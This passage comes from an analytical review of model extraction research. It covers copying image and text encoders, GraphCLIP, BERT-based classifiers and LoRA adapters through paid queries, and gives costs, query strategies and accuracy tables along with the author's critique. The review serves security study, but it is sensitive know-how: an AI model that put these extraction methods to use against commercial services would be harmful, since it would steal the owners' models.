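At least two of the three real encoders were larger than the ones the researchers trained themselves. Google's ImageNet encoder and the version of CLIP that Liu and colleagues attacked are both variants of ResNet-50, with 2,048 and 1,024 numbers per embedding. Clarifai doesn't disclose its encoder's architecture. The attacker queried Google's encoder with 64,058 photographs from STL10, CLIP with 113,000 and Clarifai's encoder with 5,000. On a single graphics processor, training the copy took 30.4 hours for Google's encoder, 53.9 hours for CLIP and about six minutes for Clarifai's. CLIP's original training took 255,744 processor-hours.

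The table gives the accuracy of heads on each victim and its copy, for handwritten digits (MNIST), clothes (Fashion-MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The last row, included for comparison, comes from a different part of the paper.

| Encoder | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | GTSRB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's ImageNet encoder | 98.18 | 91.49 | 72.73 | 75.29 |
| Copy | 98.70 | 89.91 | 78.56 | 76.96 |
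| CLIP | 98.66 | 90.37 | 70.87 | 80.46 |
| Copy | 96.56 | 84.75 | 71.27 | 74.50 |
| Clarifai's encoder | 97.39 | 89.57 | 67.21 | 61.00 |
| Copy | 97.04 | 88.15 | 68.42 | 58.16 |
| ResNet-18 pre-trained on STL10, no queries | 97.63 | 89.98 | 56.97 | 74.97 |

The attacker who copied Clarifai's encoder paid $16 for queries, while an honest customer paid $931.60 to train and test the four classifiers. The copy scored 0.4 to 2.8 points lower than the original on three of the tasks and 1.2 points higher on the fourth.

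The last row makes the CLIP result look weaker. It shows one of the three victim encoders that Liu and colleagues trained themselves, a ResNet-18 pre-trained from scratch on 105,000 STL10 images in about 26 hours. The attacker who copied CLIP also had these images. Pre-training on them instead of sending CLIP 113,000 queries might have produced an encoder that matched or beat the copy on digits, clothes and traffic signs, and did worse only on house numbers. The comparison isn't clean, because the ResNet-18 worked with 32-pixel images and the CLIP copy with images enlarged to 224 pixels, but it is the one an attacker would care about.

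One problem is that these tasks hardly need CLIP. On Fashion-MNIST, CLIP beats the STL10 encoder by only 0.4 points. MNIST is even easier. The heads in these experiments have two hidden layers, and a network of that size can classify MNIST digits from raw pixels with roughly 98% accuracy. A score of 97% on MNIST is therefore little evidence of a copy's quality.

### When the copy beats the original

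Liu and colleagues report that their copies keep at least 98% of the accuracy of the three victim encoders they trained themselves. When classifying house numbers, the copies reach 125% to 129% of the victims' accuracy. For example, the victim trained on CIFAR-10 scored 59.63% and its copy scored 77.04%.

The copy can't have gained those extra 17 points by imitating a victim that lacks them. Liu and colleagues suspect that house numbers resemble the attacker's ImageNet pictures more than they resemble the victim's pre-training data. If so, the ratio reflects both how well the copy imitates the victim and how well the attacker's own images suit the task. On traffic signs, the no-query encoder already has a ratio of 89%, and the theft raises it to 98%. The 98% therefore overstates the share of functionality stolen, which should be measured from the 89% baseline.

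Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022) help to separate the two effects with an experiment in *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*. They copied a victim encoder trained on CIFAR-10 by querying it with photographs of house numbers, then tested the copy on both kinds of image.

| Queries | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | House-number accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
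| 500 | 35.7 | 26.4 |
| 1,000 | 38.6 | 40.4 |
| 5,000 | 50.5 | 72.7 |
| 10,000 | 59.3 | 73.1 |
| 20,000 | 69.3 | 72.8 |
| 30,000 | 69.9 | 67.5 |
| 50,000 | 71.8 | 67.1 |
| Victim | 79.0 | 65.1 |

At 5,000 queries, the copy beats the victim by 7.6 points on house numbers but trails it by 28.5 on CIFAR-10. With more queries, it becomes a better copy on CIFAR-10, and its lead on house numbers shrinks to 2 points. That lead probably came from the copy's own training images and shrank as the copy became more like the victim. Measured on house numbers alone, the theft would appear to get worse after 10,000 queries.

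### Contrastive losses

The copy in that experiment learned from InfoNCE, a contrastive loss that owners also use in pre-training. Let s(i, j) be the cosine similarity between the copy's embedding of image i and the victim's embedding of image j. In its basic form, the loss for image i is

−log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over a batch of images and τ is a small constant. The loss is low when the copy's vector lies much closer to the victim's vector for the same image than to its vectors for other images.

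InfoNCE is a weaker requirement than matching the embedding. In a batch of 100 images with τ = 0.07, if the copy's vector has similarity 0.6 with the right embedding and 0.1 with each of the other 99, the loss is about 0.08, compared with 4.6 if all the similarities were equal. The loss can barely fall further, even though two unit vectors with similarity 0.6 are still a Euclidean distance of 0.89 apart. InfoNCE mostly teaches the copy which images the victim treats as alike, and a head may need little more than that.

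Dziedzic and colleagues compared several losses by stealing a CIFAR-10 victim with 9,000 queries. Heads on the victim scored 79.0% on CIFAR-10, 67.9% on STL10 and 65.1% on house numbers. On the same three datasets, heads on copies trained with mean squared error, the plain matching loss, scored 75.5%, 64.8% and 58.8%. Copies trained with InfoNCE scored 75.5%, 64.6% and 69.6%. Those trained with soft nearest neighbours, which like InfoNCE contrasts matching pairs with mismatched ones, scored 76.9%, 67.1% and 67.3%. Two other losses did much worse.

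They also tried a loss that uses labels for the query images, which gave the highest CIFAR-10 score, 78.5%. I'd set this result aside when choosing an attack, because the queries and their labels came from the CIFAR-10 test set, which is also the standard set for measuring CIFAR-10 accuracy. The same thing happened with a victim trained on house numbers, where the labelled attack scored 92.1% on house numbers, compared with the victim's 80.5%, but only 42.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with the victim's 57.5%.

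Dziedzic and colleagues also tried a more elaborate attack that exploits how contrastive training works. During pre-training, the owner puts a small network, the projection head, on top of the encoder and computes the loss on its outputs. The owner usually discards this head afterwards. The researchers rebuilt a projection head from the victim's embeddings and trained the copy through it. CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 76.9% to 59.9%, and it was still only 75.6% with the owner's real projection head. Working directly on the embeddings was simpler and at least as good on two of the three tasks.

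Their hardest victim was a public ResNet-50 encoder pre-trained on 1.2 million ImageNet images. The table shows the attacker's results for different numbers of ImageNet queries. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories.

| Loss and queries | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL10 | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Victim | 90.3 | 71.5 | 94.9 | 79.4 | 91.9 |
| InfoNCE, 50,000 | 65.2 | 35.1 | 64.9 | 62.1 | 88.5 |
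| InfoNCE, 100,000 | 68.1 | 38.9 | 63.1 | 61.5 | 89.0 |
| InfoNCE, 200,000 | 79.0 | 53.4 | 81.2 | 48.3 | 90.5 |
| InfoNCE, 250,000 | 80.0 | 57.0 | 85.8 | 71.5 | 90.2 |
| Squared error, 200,000 | 56.1 | 22.6 | 47.8 | 55.4 | 87.6 |

On Fashion-MNIST, 50,000 queries are enough for 96% of the victim's accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the same copy has 49%, and five times as many queries bring it only to 80%. StolenEncoder's four test tasks include Fashion-MNIST but nothing like CIFAR-100, so its ratios near 100% may owe a lot to the choice of tasks. (The house-number column, which drops to 48.3% and then jumps to 71.5%, is also a warning against reading much into any single cell.)

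The best loss depended on the number of queries. When the attacker queried the CIFAR-10 victim encoder with house-number photographs, squared error did better at 1,000 queries, with 43.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against 38.6% for InfoNCE. The two were level at 10,000 queries. At 50,000, InfoNCE did better, with 71.8% against 61.6%.

Dziedzic and colleagues also tested whether embeddings reveal more than predictions do. They built a CIFAR-10 classifier on their encoder, copied the classifier using its predictions, and trained new heads on the copy. These heads scored 66.9% on CIFAR-10 and 38.1% on house numbers, while heads on a copy made from embeddings scored 75.5% and 69.6%. The gap is much wider on house numbers, which the classifier wasn't built for, as one would expect if predictions reveal little about what the encoder learned beyond the classifier's task.

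### Averaging several views of an image

StolenEncoder assumes that the victim gives similar embeddings to all versions of an image. *Refine, Discriminate and Align* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) disputed this. They plotted a victim's embeddings of 500 altered crops of the same picture and found that some shifted towards the embeddings of other pictures. The embedding of any single version is therefore an unreliable target for training a copy.

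Their attack, RDA, makes n altered crops of each query image, usually ten, queries them all, and averages the answers:

p(x) = (1/n) Σ f(A_c(x)), for c = 1 to n

The copy learns to match p(x), the average of the n embeddings, which is called the prototype of x. For any vector v, the average squared distance from v to the n embeddings equals the squared distance from v to p(x), plus a constant that doesn't depend on v. So under a squared loss, training the copy on the prototype has the same effect as training it on all n embeddings at once. The attacker makes n|D| queries before training and none afterwards. With 2,500 images and n = 10, that is 25,000 queries, a tenth of what Cont-Steal, the contrastive attack from *Can't Steal?*, needs when it queries a new version of every image in each of 100 epochs.

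RDA also changes the loss, which now has two parts. The first is contrastive, much like InfoNCE. The second is the logarithm of the squared distance minus the logarithm of the cosine similarity, so it depends on both the length and the direction of the vectors. Because of the logarithm, the same reduction in squared distance lowers the loss more when the match is already good. Going from 0.4 to 0.3 lowers it by 0.29, while going from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers it by 0.12.

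Wu and colleagues ran each competing attack on a CIFAR-10 victim encoder, using the same 2,500 query images. For each of seven tasks, they divided the copy's accuracy by the victim's, then averaged the ratios.

| Attack | Queries | Average ratio (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching embeddings only | 2,500 | 64.0 |
| StolenEncoder | 2,500 | 82.1 |
| Cont-Steal | 250,000 | 88.5 |
| RDA, one query per image | 2,500 | 89.8 |
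| RDA, ten queries per image | 25,000 | 93.7 |

Only part of RDA's advantage comes from the prototypes. With one query per image there is nothing to average, yet RDA still beats StolenEncoder by almost 8 points. That gain must come from the new loss and from training on five altered versions of each image at every step. Going from one query per image to ten adds another 4 points.

If the attacker has a fixed number of queries, averaging can hurt. Wu and colleagues divided 2,500 queries among different numbers of images and measured CIFAR-10 accuracy. Five crops each of 500 images gave 65.4%, two each of 1,250 gave 71.4%, and one query for each of 2,500 images gave 76.4%. With 25,000 queries, RDA on 2,500 images reached 78.5%, and StolenEncoder on 25,000 different images reached 76.2%. This comparison leaves out RDA's loss with 25,000 different images. I suspect that would do best, since doubling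 the number of images from 2,500 to 5,000 (with ten crops each) raised accuracy from 78.8% to 81.6%, whereas going from ten crops to a hundred raised it only to 79.0%. If so, prototypes would be most useful to an attacker who is short of images rather than queries, which is unusual for ordinary photographs but plausible for medical scans.

Wu and colleagues' tests of the loss contradict StolenEncoder. Averaged over seven tasks, their copies scored 61.0% when trained with squared error, 72.5% with cosine similarity, and 73.3% with the full RDA loss. On traffic signs, cosine similarity beat squared error by 55.5% to 32.8%, while StolenEncoder had found it 15 to 18 points worse than straight-line distance. Squared error uses the square of that distance, but the reversal seems a large effect for such a small change.

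The heads may explain part of the difference. A cosine loss leaves the length of the copy's vectors free, and that length affects how quickly a head learns at a fixed learning rate. Liu and colleagues trained heads with two hidden layers for 500 epochs, while Wu and colleagues trained linear heads for 100. Neither paper tests this explanation. Differences in set-up do matter, though. StolenEncoder's ratio on traffic signs is 98% in its own paper and 64% in Wu and colleagues' version, although both used a CIFAR-10 victim and 2,500 query images.

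RDA did worse against CLIP than against small encoders. Wu and colleagues used 60,000 images. At the default ten crops per image, that means 600,000 queries, which would cost $1,920 at Clarifai's price. The copy, a ResNet-18, scored 55.8% on traffic signs, compared with CLIP's 68.6%, and 57.6% on house numbers, compared with 69.5%. They also had to reduce the relative weight of the contrastive part of the loss. CLIP learned to place images and captions in the same space, so its image embeddings are bunched together, and a loss that pushes different images apart destroys this arrangement.

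### Text, graphs and larger encoders

Much the same method works on text. According to Tamber and colleagues, a 2023 attack copied encoders built on BERT and similar networks, but assumed that the attacker knew the victim's architecture and training data. Their own attack on OpenAI's and Cohere's services did not assume this. The smaller version of BERT produces 768 numbers per text and OpenAI's encoder returns 3,072, so they added a linear layer to their copies to convert the 768 numbers into 3,072. They then minimized cosine distance, which is safe here because both services return vectors of length 1.

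The search tests used questions from the same source as the texts. As the number of texts increased from 100,000 to 8.7 million, the score for the BERT-base copy of Cohere's encoder rose from 67.5 to 71.4, against 71.1 for the original. The score for the copy of OpenAI's encoder rose from 59.4 to 68.6, against 71.7 for the original. An attacker might not have to pay for Cohere's embeddings, since the company had published embeddings of the same web passages for researchers.

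Contrastive losses helped a lot with images but hurt performance here. With 100,000 texts from Cohere, cosine distance gave an average score of 52.1 over six test sets, while the loss from *Can't Steal?* gave 47.1 or 21.2, depending on τ. Tamber and colleagues suggest that pushing apart the embeddings of similar texts is counterproductive. This is consistent with the trouble Wu and colleagues had with CLIP. A contrastive loss seems to require query inputs whose embeddings from the victim are far apart.

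An attacker can also copy two encoders at once. Tamber and colleagues joined the OpenAI and Cohere vectors for each text end to end and trained one BERT-large model to reproduce the combined vector. It averaged 57.7 on the six test sets, compared with 56.7 for a copy of Cohere's encoder alone and 55.0 for a copy of OpenAI's. The originals scored 59.1 and 60.2.

*A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models*, from late 2025, reports the most demanding extraction test of a multimodal encoder. The victim, GraphCLIP, has a public text encoder and a secret graph encoder with 128 million weights, trained to place each node of a graph near a text description of that node. To classify a node, a user embeds a sentence for each category, such as "a paper about deep learning", and picks the sentence whose vector is closest to the node's. The user trains no new head that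 could correct for a rotation of the vectors, so a copy has to reproduce the victim's actual vectors to be useful.

The attack minimizes only the squared error between the two graph encoders' vectors. The paper argues that this should be enough. Suppose that the copy is within ε of the victim on every queried node, and that every new node is within ε of some queried node according to both encoders. Then the two embeddings of the new node are less than 3ε apart. Label vectors have length 1, so replacing the victim's embedding with the copy's can change the difference between two labels' scores by at most 6ε. The top-scoring label must therefore stay the same wherever it leads by more than 6ε under the victim's embedding, but the argument gives no guarantee for smaller leads.

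The copies were about as accurate as the victim but didn't agree with it very closely. The attacker had unlimited queries and the same public graphs that the owner had used, but not the private text descriptions. Over seven test graphs, the victim averaged 62.4% accuracy. A copy with 2.9 million weights and a simpler architecture averaged 62.0% and agreed with the victim on 83% of nodes. A copy with 11.1 million weights and the victim's own type of architecture agreed on 86% but was only 58.1% accurate. Which copy is better for the attacker depends on whether they want to use it or to study the original.

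The paper argues that the attack should extend to any encoder aligned with a public text encoder, including those for images and sound, but it tests only GraphCLIP. Liu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both ran experiments on CLIP, but they trained new heads on the copied encoder and never used it with CLIP's text encoder, so their results don't show whether the attack extends beyond GraphCLIP.

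These experiments also don't show what would happen with a large, current image encoder. The size of Clarifai's encoder, which Liu and colleagues attacked in 2022, is unknown, and the largest of the other image encoders attacked is ResNet-50, a 2015 design with about 25 million weights. Wu and colleagues say that attacks designed for larger encoders built on transformers, the architecture behind BERT, remain largely unexplored. Some of the more recent work on images addresses other questions. *BESA*, for example, concerns services that alter their embeddings before returning them.

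The newest commercial victims among text encoders are the two that Tamber and colleagues attacked in 2024, and neither company has disclosed its encoder's size. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) still cites that attack and the one from 2023 in its review of text-encoder theft. GraphCLIP's copies had less than a tenth of its weights, so a larger victim isn't necessarily harder to copy. But the CLIP and CIFAR-100 results suggest that the more an encoder has learned beyond what simple tasks require, the more queries an attacker needs to copy it.

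## Copying a fine-tuned model whose base encoder is public

An attacker stealing an encoder has to reproduce vectors that a customer might use for any task. When the target is a classifier built on a public encoder, the attacker can download most of the model and needs queries only to learn the classifier's task. The attacker sends the classifier a set of inputs and saves its outputs, then adds a new head to a public encoder and fine-tunes both on the saved input-output pairs, much as the owner did with the original labels.

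Write the victim as g(x) = h(f(x)) again. The attacker's copy is ĝ(x) = ĥ(f̂(x)), where f̂ starts from the owner's base encoder or from another public encoder, and ĥ starts from random numbers. If the service returns soft labels, the attacker minimizes

average over x in D of −Σ_c g_c(x) log ĝ_c(x)

where D is the query set and g_c(x) is the probability that the victim gives to class c. For any x, the sum is smallest when the copy gives every class the same probability as the victim does. With hard labels, g_c(x) is 1 for the victim's answer and 0 for every other class, and the formula becomes the ordinary loss for training a classifier.

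In a classifier that uses BERT-large to sort sentences into positive and negative, the head turns 1,024 numbers into two scores and has 2,050 weights, while the encoder has about 340 million. Because the original encoder is public, the attacker has to learn only the head from scratch. Fine-tuning also changed the encoder's weights, but the copy only has to imitate the effect of those changes on this one task.

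### Four services built on BERT

Krishna and colleagues built four victim models by fine-tuning BERT-large on public datasets. The SST2 victim labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The MNLI victim receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The SQuAD 1.1 victim receives a paragraph and a question and returns the stretch of the paragraph that contains the answer. The BoolQ victim answers yes-or-no questions about a paragraph.

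The attacker has no data from these tasks, so he builds his queries from Wikipedia text. One method, RANDOM, strings together unrelated words. For SST2, it matches the length of a real Wikipedia sentence, using words drawn at random from the 10,000 most common. One such query was "cent 1977, preparation (120 remote Program finance add broader protection", to which the victim model assigned a 76.5% probability of being negative. The other method, WIKI, uses real sentences or paragraphs, and for SST2 and MNLI it replaces their rare words with common ones.

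Three of the tasks need two related inputs, and drawing both independently doesn't work well. For MNLI, the attacker makes the hypothesis by copying the premise and replacing three words at random. For SQuAD, the attacker draws 5 to 15 words from the paragraph, puts a word such as "What" in front and adds a question mark. BoolQ questions start with a word such as "is" or "did" and have no question mark. The questions for both tasks are nonsense even when the paragraph is real.

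In the main experiment, the attacker sent as many queries as the owner had training examples. The SQuAD scores are F1 scores, which give partial credit when two answers share some of their words.

| Task | Queries | Price | Victim | RANDOM copy: accuracy / agreement | WIKI copy: accuracy / agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST2 | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1 | 90.1 / 92.8 | 91.4 / 94.9 |
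| MNLI | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8 | 76.3 / 80.4 | 77.8 / 82.2 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 / 78.1 | 86.1 / 86.6 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1 | training failed | 66.8 / 72.5 |
| BoolQ, 50 times the queries | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1 | not reported | 72.7 / 84.7 |

The prices are based on Google's rates at the time. Google sold sentiment analysis but had no service for the other tasks, so Krishna and colleagues estimated the prices for those from similar services.

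The WIKI copies kept 98% of the victim's score on SST2, 95% on SQuAD and 91% on MNLI. On BoolQ, the copy made with 9,427 queries kept 88%, but always giving the more common answer scores 62.1%. The victim scored 14 points above that baseline, and the copy only 4.7. A copy made with fifty times as many queries scored 10.6 points above it.

On a task with only two classes, accuracy and agreement together determine how many mistakes the victim and the copy share. On SST2, the victim was wrong on 6.9% of sentences, the WIKI copy was wrong on 8.6%, and they disagreed on 5.1%. Both were therefore wrong on (6.9 + 8.6 − 5.1)/2 = 5.2% of sentences, so the copy repeated about three quarters of the victim's mistakes. Some of these sentences are probably hard for any model, and comparison with a separately trained classifier would have shown how many.

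Fewer queries were often enough. On SST2, a copy trained with 6,735 Wikipedia sentences as queries reached 89.6% accuracy, and using more than 67,349 brought no real improvement. The SQuAD copy kept improving with more queries and reached 89.4 F1 at about 876,000. On MNLI, accuracy levelled off below 80%, even with 3.9 million queries.

Krishna and colleagues also trained models on parts of the owner's data, which shows how useful real labels are. Training on a tenth of MNLI, about 39,000 labelled pairs, gave 81.9% accuracy, better than any of the copies. An attacker might therefore do better to pay people to label real sentence pairs, but each label would have to cost about a cent to match the $388 price of the main attack. On SST2, a tenth of the data gave 90.4%, about the same as the RANDOM copy, which used ten times as many queries as there were examples in that tenth.

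Hiding the probabilities made little difference. With only hard labels, the accuracy of the WIKI copies fell by 0.1 points on SST2, 0.7 on MNLI and 0.8 on BoolQ. On SST2, the attacker needed very little information from the victim. The 67,349 hard labels carry at most one bit each, or about 8 kilobytes in total. The copy's weights take up more than a gigabyte, and nearly everything else in them came from the public encoder.

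### Does the theft depend on pre-training?

Krishna and colleagues describe the attack as feasible only because of the shift towards fine-tuning large public models. Their argument comes down to three premises:

1. The victim consists of a public encoder, slightly changed by fine-tuning, and a small head.
2. The attacker can download the same encoder, or one that is at least as good.
3. A model that starts from such an encoder can learn a task from cheap queries, even if they look nothing like the task's real inputs.

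An attacker can therefore copy the victim with few resources and none of the owner's data. The victims in these experiments were made by lightly changing a public encoder.

An attacker may not know which encoder the owner used, so Krishna and colleagues tried different combinations of BERT-large and the smaller BERT-base as the owner's and attacker's encoders. They trained all the copies using WIKI queries.

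| Victim's encoder | Copy's encoder | MNLI accuracy (%) | SQuAD F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 77.8 | 86.1 |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 76.3 | 84.2 |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 75.7 | 83.0 |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 72.5 | 81.2 |

The attacker did better with BERT-large, whichever encoder the victim used. Matching the victim's encoder also helped. BERT-base copies did better against the BERT-base victim than against the BERT-large one, even though BERT-large usually makes the more accurate classifier. But a better encoder can make up for a mismatch. Against a BERT-large victim, a copy that started from XLNet-large scored 89.2 F1 on SQuAD, compared with 86.1 for a BERT-large copy. Most of that gain reflects XLNet's quality, since it also beat BERT-large by 2.2 points when both were trained on SQuAD's own questions and answers.

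To test the claim about cheap queries, Krishna and colleagues gave the attacker QANet, a question-answering network with 1.3 million randomly initialized weights. They trained it with and without GloVe, a public table of pre-trained word vectors. All figures are F1 scores on SQuAD.

| Training questions | Source of the answers | BERT-large | QANet with GloVe | QANet without GloVe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
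| SQuAD's own | SQuAD | 90.6 | 79.6 | 70.6 |
| SQuAD's own | Victim | not reported | 79.5 | 70.3 |
| WIKI | Victim | 86.1 | 58.9 | 54.0 |
| RANDOM | Victim | 79.1 | 55.9 | 43.2 |

With SQuAD's own questions, QANet learned as much from the victim's answers as from the true ones. An attacker who has real questions can copy the victim's behaviour into a network without a pre-trained encoder, though this network was too weak to match the victim. Pre-training mattered much more when the questions were nonsense. Switching to WIKI queries lowered BERT-large's score by 4.5 points and that of QANet with GloVe by more than 20. This evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Krishna and colleagues draw. Pre-training makes it possible to steal a good model without data from its task, but model theft doesn't always require pre-training, as Tramèr and colleagues had already shown with small classifiers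 in 2016.

Even this conclusion rests on comparing BERT-large with QANet, a very different network that is hundreds of times smaller. Training BERT-large itself from random weights would be a cleaner test. Adding GloVe to QANet raised its score by 12.7 points with RANDOM queries, 4.9 with WIKI queries and 9.2 with SQuAD's own questions and the victim's answers, so a little pre-training didn't consistently help more when the queries were worse.

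### Why meaningless queries work

A classifier returns an answer for any string of words and uses the same weights for nonsense as for real sentences. This could help an attacker copy an SST2 model, because a word such as "dull" presumably lowers the score in most contexts, so random lists of words can reveal its effect. It is less obvious how training on nonsense could help a copy compare two sentences.

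The MNLI experiments suggest that the queries need to produce a balanced mix of labels. When the hypothesis was an unrelated Wikipedia sentence, the victim almost always predicted "neutral" or "contradiction", and the copy reached only 52.0% accuracy. When the hypothesis was the premise with its words shuffled, the victim usually predicted "entailment", and the copy reached 56.1%. Replacing one word in the premise instead raised accuracy to 72.8%, and replacing three raised it to 76.0%. These replacements produced a balanced set of labels, so the copy could learn which differences between sentences affected the victim's prediction.

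Grammar mattered surprisingly little. Premises made of random words from MNLI's vocabulary gave 78.1%, slightly more than real Wikipedia sentences, although the attacker would need to know that vocabulary. For SQuAD, adding a question word and a question mark to nonsense questions raised F1 from 71.0 to 79.1 with random paragraphs, and from 81.7 to 86.1 with Wikipedia paragraphs.

Many of the answers to nonsense queries reveal nothing about the task, though. Krishna and colleagues trained five SQuAD victims on the same data, changing only the random seed. The victims' answers matched each other with an average F1 of 90.4 on SQuAD's test questions, 53.0 on WIKI queries and 41.2 on RANDOM ones. Where the answers differ, they depend partly on the seed. Copies trained on the queries with the most agreement were consistently better than copies trained on the same number of other queries. An attacker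 with only one victim can't select queries this way, but Krishna and colleagues suggest measuring agreement among several copies instead.

People could make little sense of even the best queries. For questions on which all five victims agreed, three annotators gave the victims' exact answer 23% of the time for WIKI and 22% for RANDOM. On real SQuAD questions, they gave the correct answer 77% of the time. The annotators mostly looked for names in the paragraph near words from the question, which may be part of what the copies learn.

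This also helps explain why the WIKI copy matched its victim with an F1 of 86.6 on real questions but only 59.2 on new nonsense questions, even though it had trained on questions of that kind. For RANDOM, the figures were 78.1 and 50.5. The copies picked up the part of the victim's behaviour that matters for real questions but missed many of its arbitrary answers to nonsense, so they are far from functionally equivalent to it.

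Nonsense queries are much less useful when the victim model can mark a question as unanswerable. A victim trained on SQuAD 2.0, where about a third of the questions have no answer in the paragraph, marked 97.2% of RANDOM queries and 78.6% of WIKI queries as unanswerable. On answerable test questions, the victim scored 82.1 F1, the RANDOM copy 26.6 and the WIKI copy 67.6. The attacker can discard the queries marked unanswerable, but then pays for about 36 RANDOM queries, or 5 WIKI queries, for every answer kept.

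The other failure was on BoolQ, where training on RANDOM queries didn't converge. Krishna and colleagues suspect that a yes-or-no answer reveals too little about such a complex task, or that the victim model was too inaccurate to copy.

### Stealing an adapter

By 2025, many owners adapted large public models without changing the original weights. A common method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which trains a small addition to some of the model's weight matrices. If W is a public matrix with d rows and k columns, the adapted model uses

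W + ABᵀ

where A has d rows and r columns, B has k rows and r columns, and r, the rank, is small. In ViT-Base, an image encoder with the same kind of architecture as BERT, a matrix of 768 by 768 has 589,824 weights. At rank 4, A and B together have 6,144, about 1% as many. The small matrices together form the adapter. The owner has to hide only the adapter and the head.

Queries can't reveal A and B themselves, for much the same reason they can't reveal a ReLU network's exact weights. Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Do PEFT Adaptations Leak Structure?* that for any invertible r-by-r matrix R, replacing A with AR and B with B(R⁻¹)ᵀ gives the same model. (PEFT, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, is the general name for methods like LoRA.) The attacker therefore aims for an adapter that behaves like the victim's.

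In *StolenLoRA*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025) attacked image classifiers fine-tuned from public encoders. Their attacker has none of the owner's photographs, but knows the class names from the service's description and can download a public encoder. The attacker can send 10,000 queries and receives soft labels.

The attacker generates images from the class names. For each class, a language model, GPT-4o mini, writes prompts that specify a subject, background, angle, lighting and style. An image generator, SDXL-Turbo, turns each prompt into a picture. In the simpler version of the attack, the attacker sends all the pictures to the victim model and trains a rank-4 adapter on its outputs. In the second version, he first trains the copy on ten pictures per class, using the class in the prompt as the label. He then generates new pictures in rounds and queries the victim on those for which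 the copy's predictions are least confident. If the copy confidently predicts the class in the prompt, he uses that class as the label without querying the victim.

The victim models were ViT-Base encoders with rank-4 adapters for five tasks. The encoders were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs. The table compares the two versions with KnockoffNets, an older attack, which here used photographs from a collection of 3 million web images. All figures are accuracy in percent.

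| Task | Victim | Same encoder: KnockoffNets | Same: all pictures queried | Same: selected queries | Different encoder: KnockoffNets | Different: all pictures queried | Different: selected queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 bird species | 88.1 | 71.0 | 75.4 | 73.2 | 6.8 | 45.7 | 50.1 |
| 256 kinds of object | 94.5 | 85.7 | 87.6 | 89.3 | 41.3 | 51.8 | 65.0 |
| 67 indoor scenes | 85.5 | 79.2 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 41.8 | 59.2 | 65.1 |
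| 101 dishes | 91.1 | 82.5 | 79.0 | 80.6 | 14.5 | 43.2 | 44.5 |
| 102 kinds of flower | 98.7 | 76.2 | 93.7 | 87.5 | 14.2 | 59.3 | 61.2 |

In Wang and colleagues' tests on indoor scenes, the copy reached 96.6% of the victim's accuracy when attacker and victim used the same encoder. With different encoders, the highest ratio was 76.1%. Wang and colleagues don't measure agreement in this comparison. The paper's abstract reports a success rate of up to 96.6% "even in cross-backbone scenarios", i.e., with different encoders, but that figure comes from the same-encoder test.

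With the same encoder, even unrelated web photographs worked fairly well, and on dishes they beat the synthetic pictures. The advantage of synthetic pictures was largest for flowers, and with a different encoder it was large for every task. The content of the prompts mattered too. When Wang and colleagues left out the language model, accuracy with the same encoder fell from 75.4% to 70.7% on birds and from 82.4% to 74.7% on indoor scenes.

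Changing the attacker's encoder lowered average accuracy with selected queries from 82.6% to 57.2%. The drop may mean that the attacker needs the victim's own encoder, or it may mean that the substitute was weaker. The XLNet result suggests that a good substitute is enough. The substitute in this experiment was also a ViT-Base, but it was pre-trained on the much smaller ImageNet-1k, without labels, by filling in hidden parts of images. A rank-4 adapter may not be enough to turn such an encoder into a good bird classifier, whoever supplies the labels. Adapting this encoder with the owner's own training data and comparing the accuracy would separate the effect of a mismatch from that of a weaker encoder.

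The comparison also lacks a no-query baseline, which matters more here than in the BERT study because a picture generated from a prompt about a goldfinch already comes with the label "goldfinch". The attacker could train on thousands of these pictures without querying the classifier, and the published results don't show how much worse his copy would be. An attacker can tell most of what the classifier does from the names of ordinary birds and dishes, but it would be harder to guess what an insurer's own claim categories cover from their names.

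Hard labels hurt this attack more than the one on BERT. With the same encoder and all pictures queried, the copy's accuracy on birds fell from 75.4% to 67.0%. With different encoders the effect varied, and accuracy on the 256 kinds of object rose from 51.8% to 56.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that hard labels may have kept the copy from fitting the synthetic pictures too closely.

### What more an attacker can learn from the public encoder

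An attacker who has the exact public model can run it alongside the victim model and subtract its outputs from the victim's. The difference shows what the owner's training changed. Yao and colleagues tested whether it also reveals the type of adaptation, such as LoRA or full fine-tuning. With full scores from BERT models adapted to MNLI, they identified the type in 8 of 12 cases (67%), compared with 25% by chance. Accuracy was only 41.7% when the test was repeated, and no better than chance with hard labels.

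Inferring the type first didn't save the attacker queries. At the largest budget, copies that used the inferred type agreed with the victim on 81.1% of inputs, compared with 79.1% for ordinary training on the victim's answers and 77.4% for copies that deliberately used the wrong type. But inferring the type also takes queries, and in all three runs the attacker needed 200 queries to reach 80% agreement if he inferred the type first and 100 if he didn't.

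A model's intermediate results are far more useful for copying it than its final outputs. *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied protocols that let a company with a private adapter and a company with private data train the adapter together without revealing the adapter or the data to each other. Some of these protocols reveal intermediate results to the data owner, who can use them to copy the adapter. The public model was RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT. The adapter had rank 4, and its owner had already trained it on thousands of other examples.

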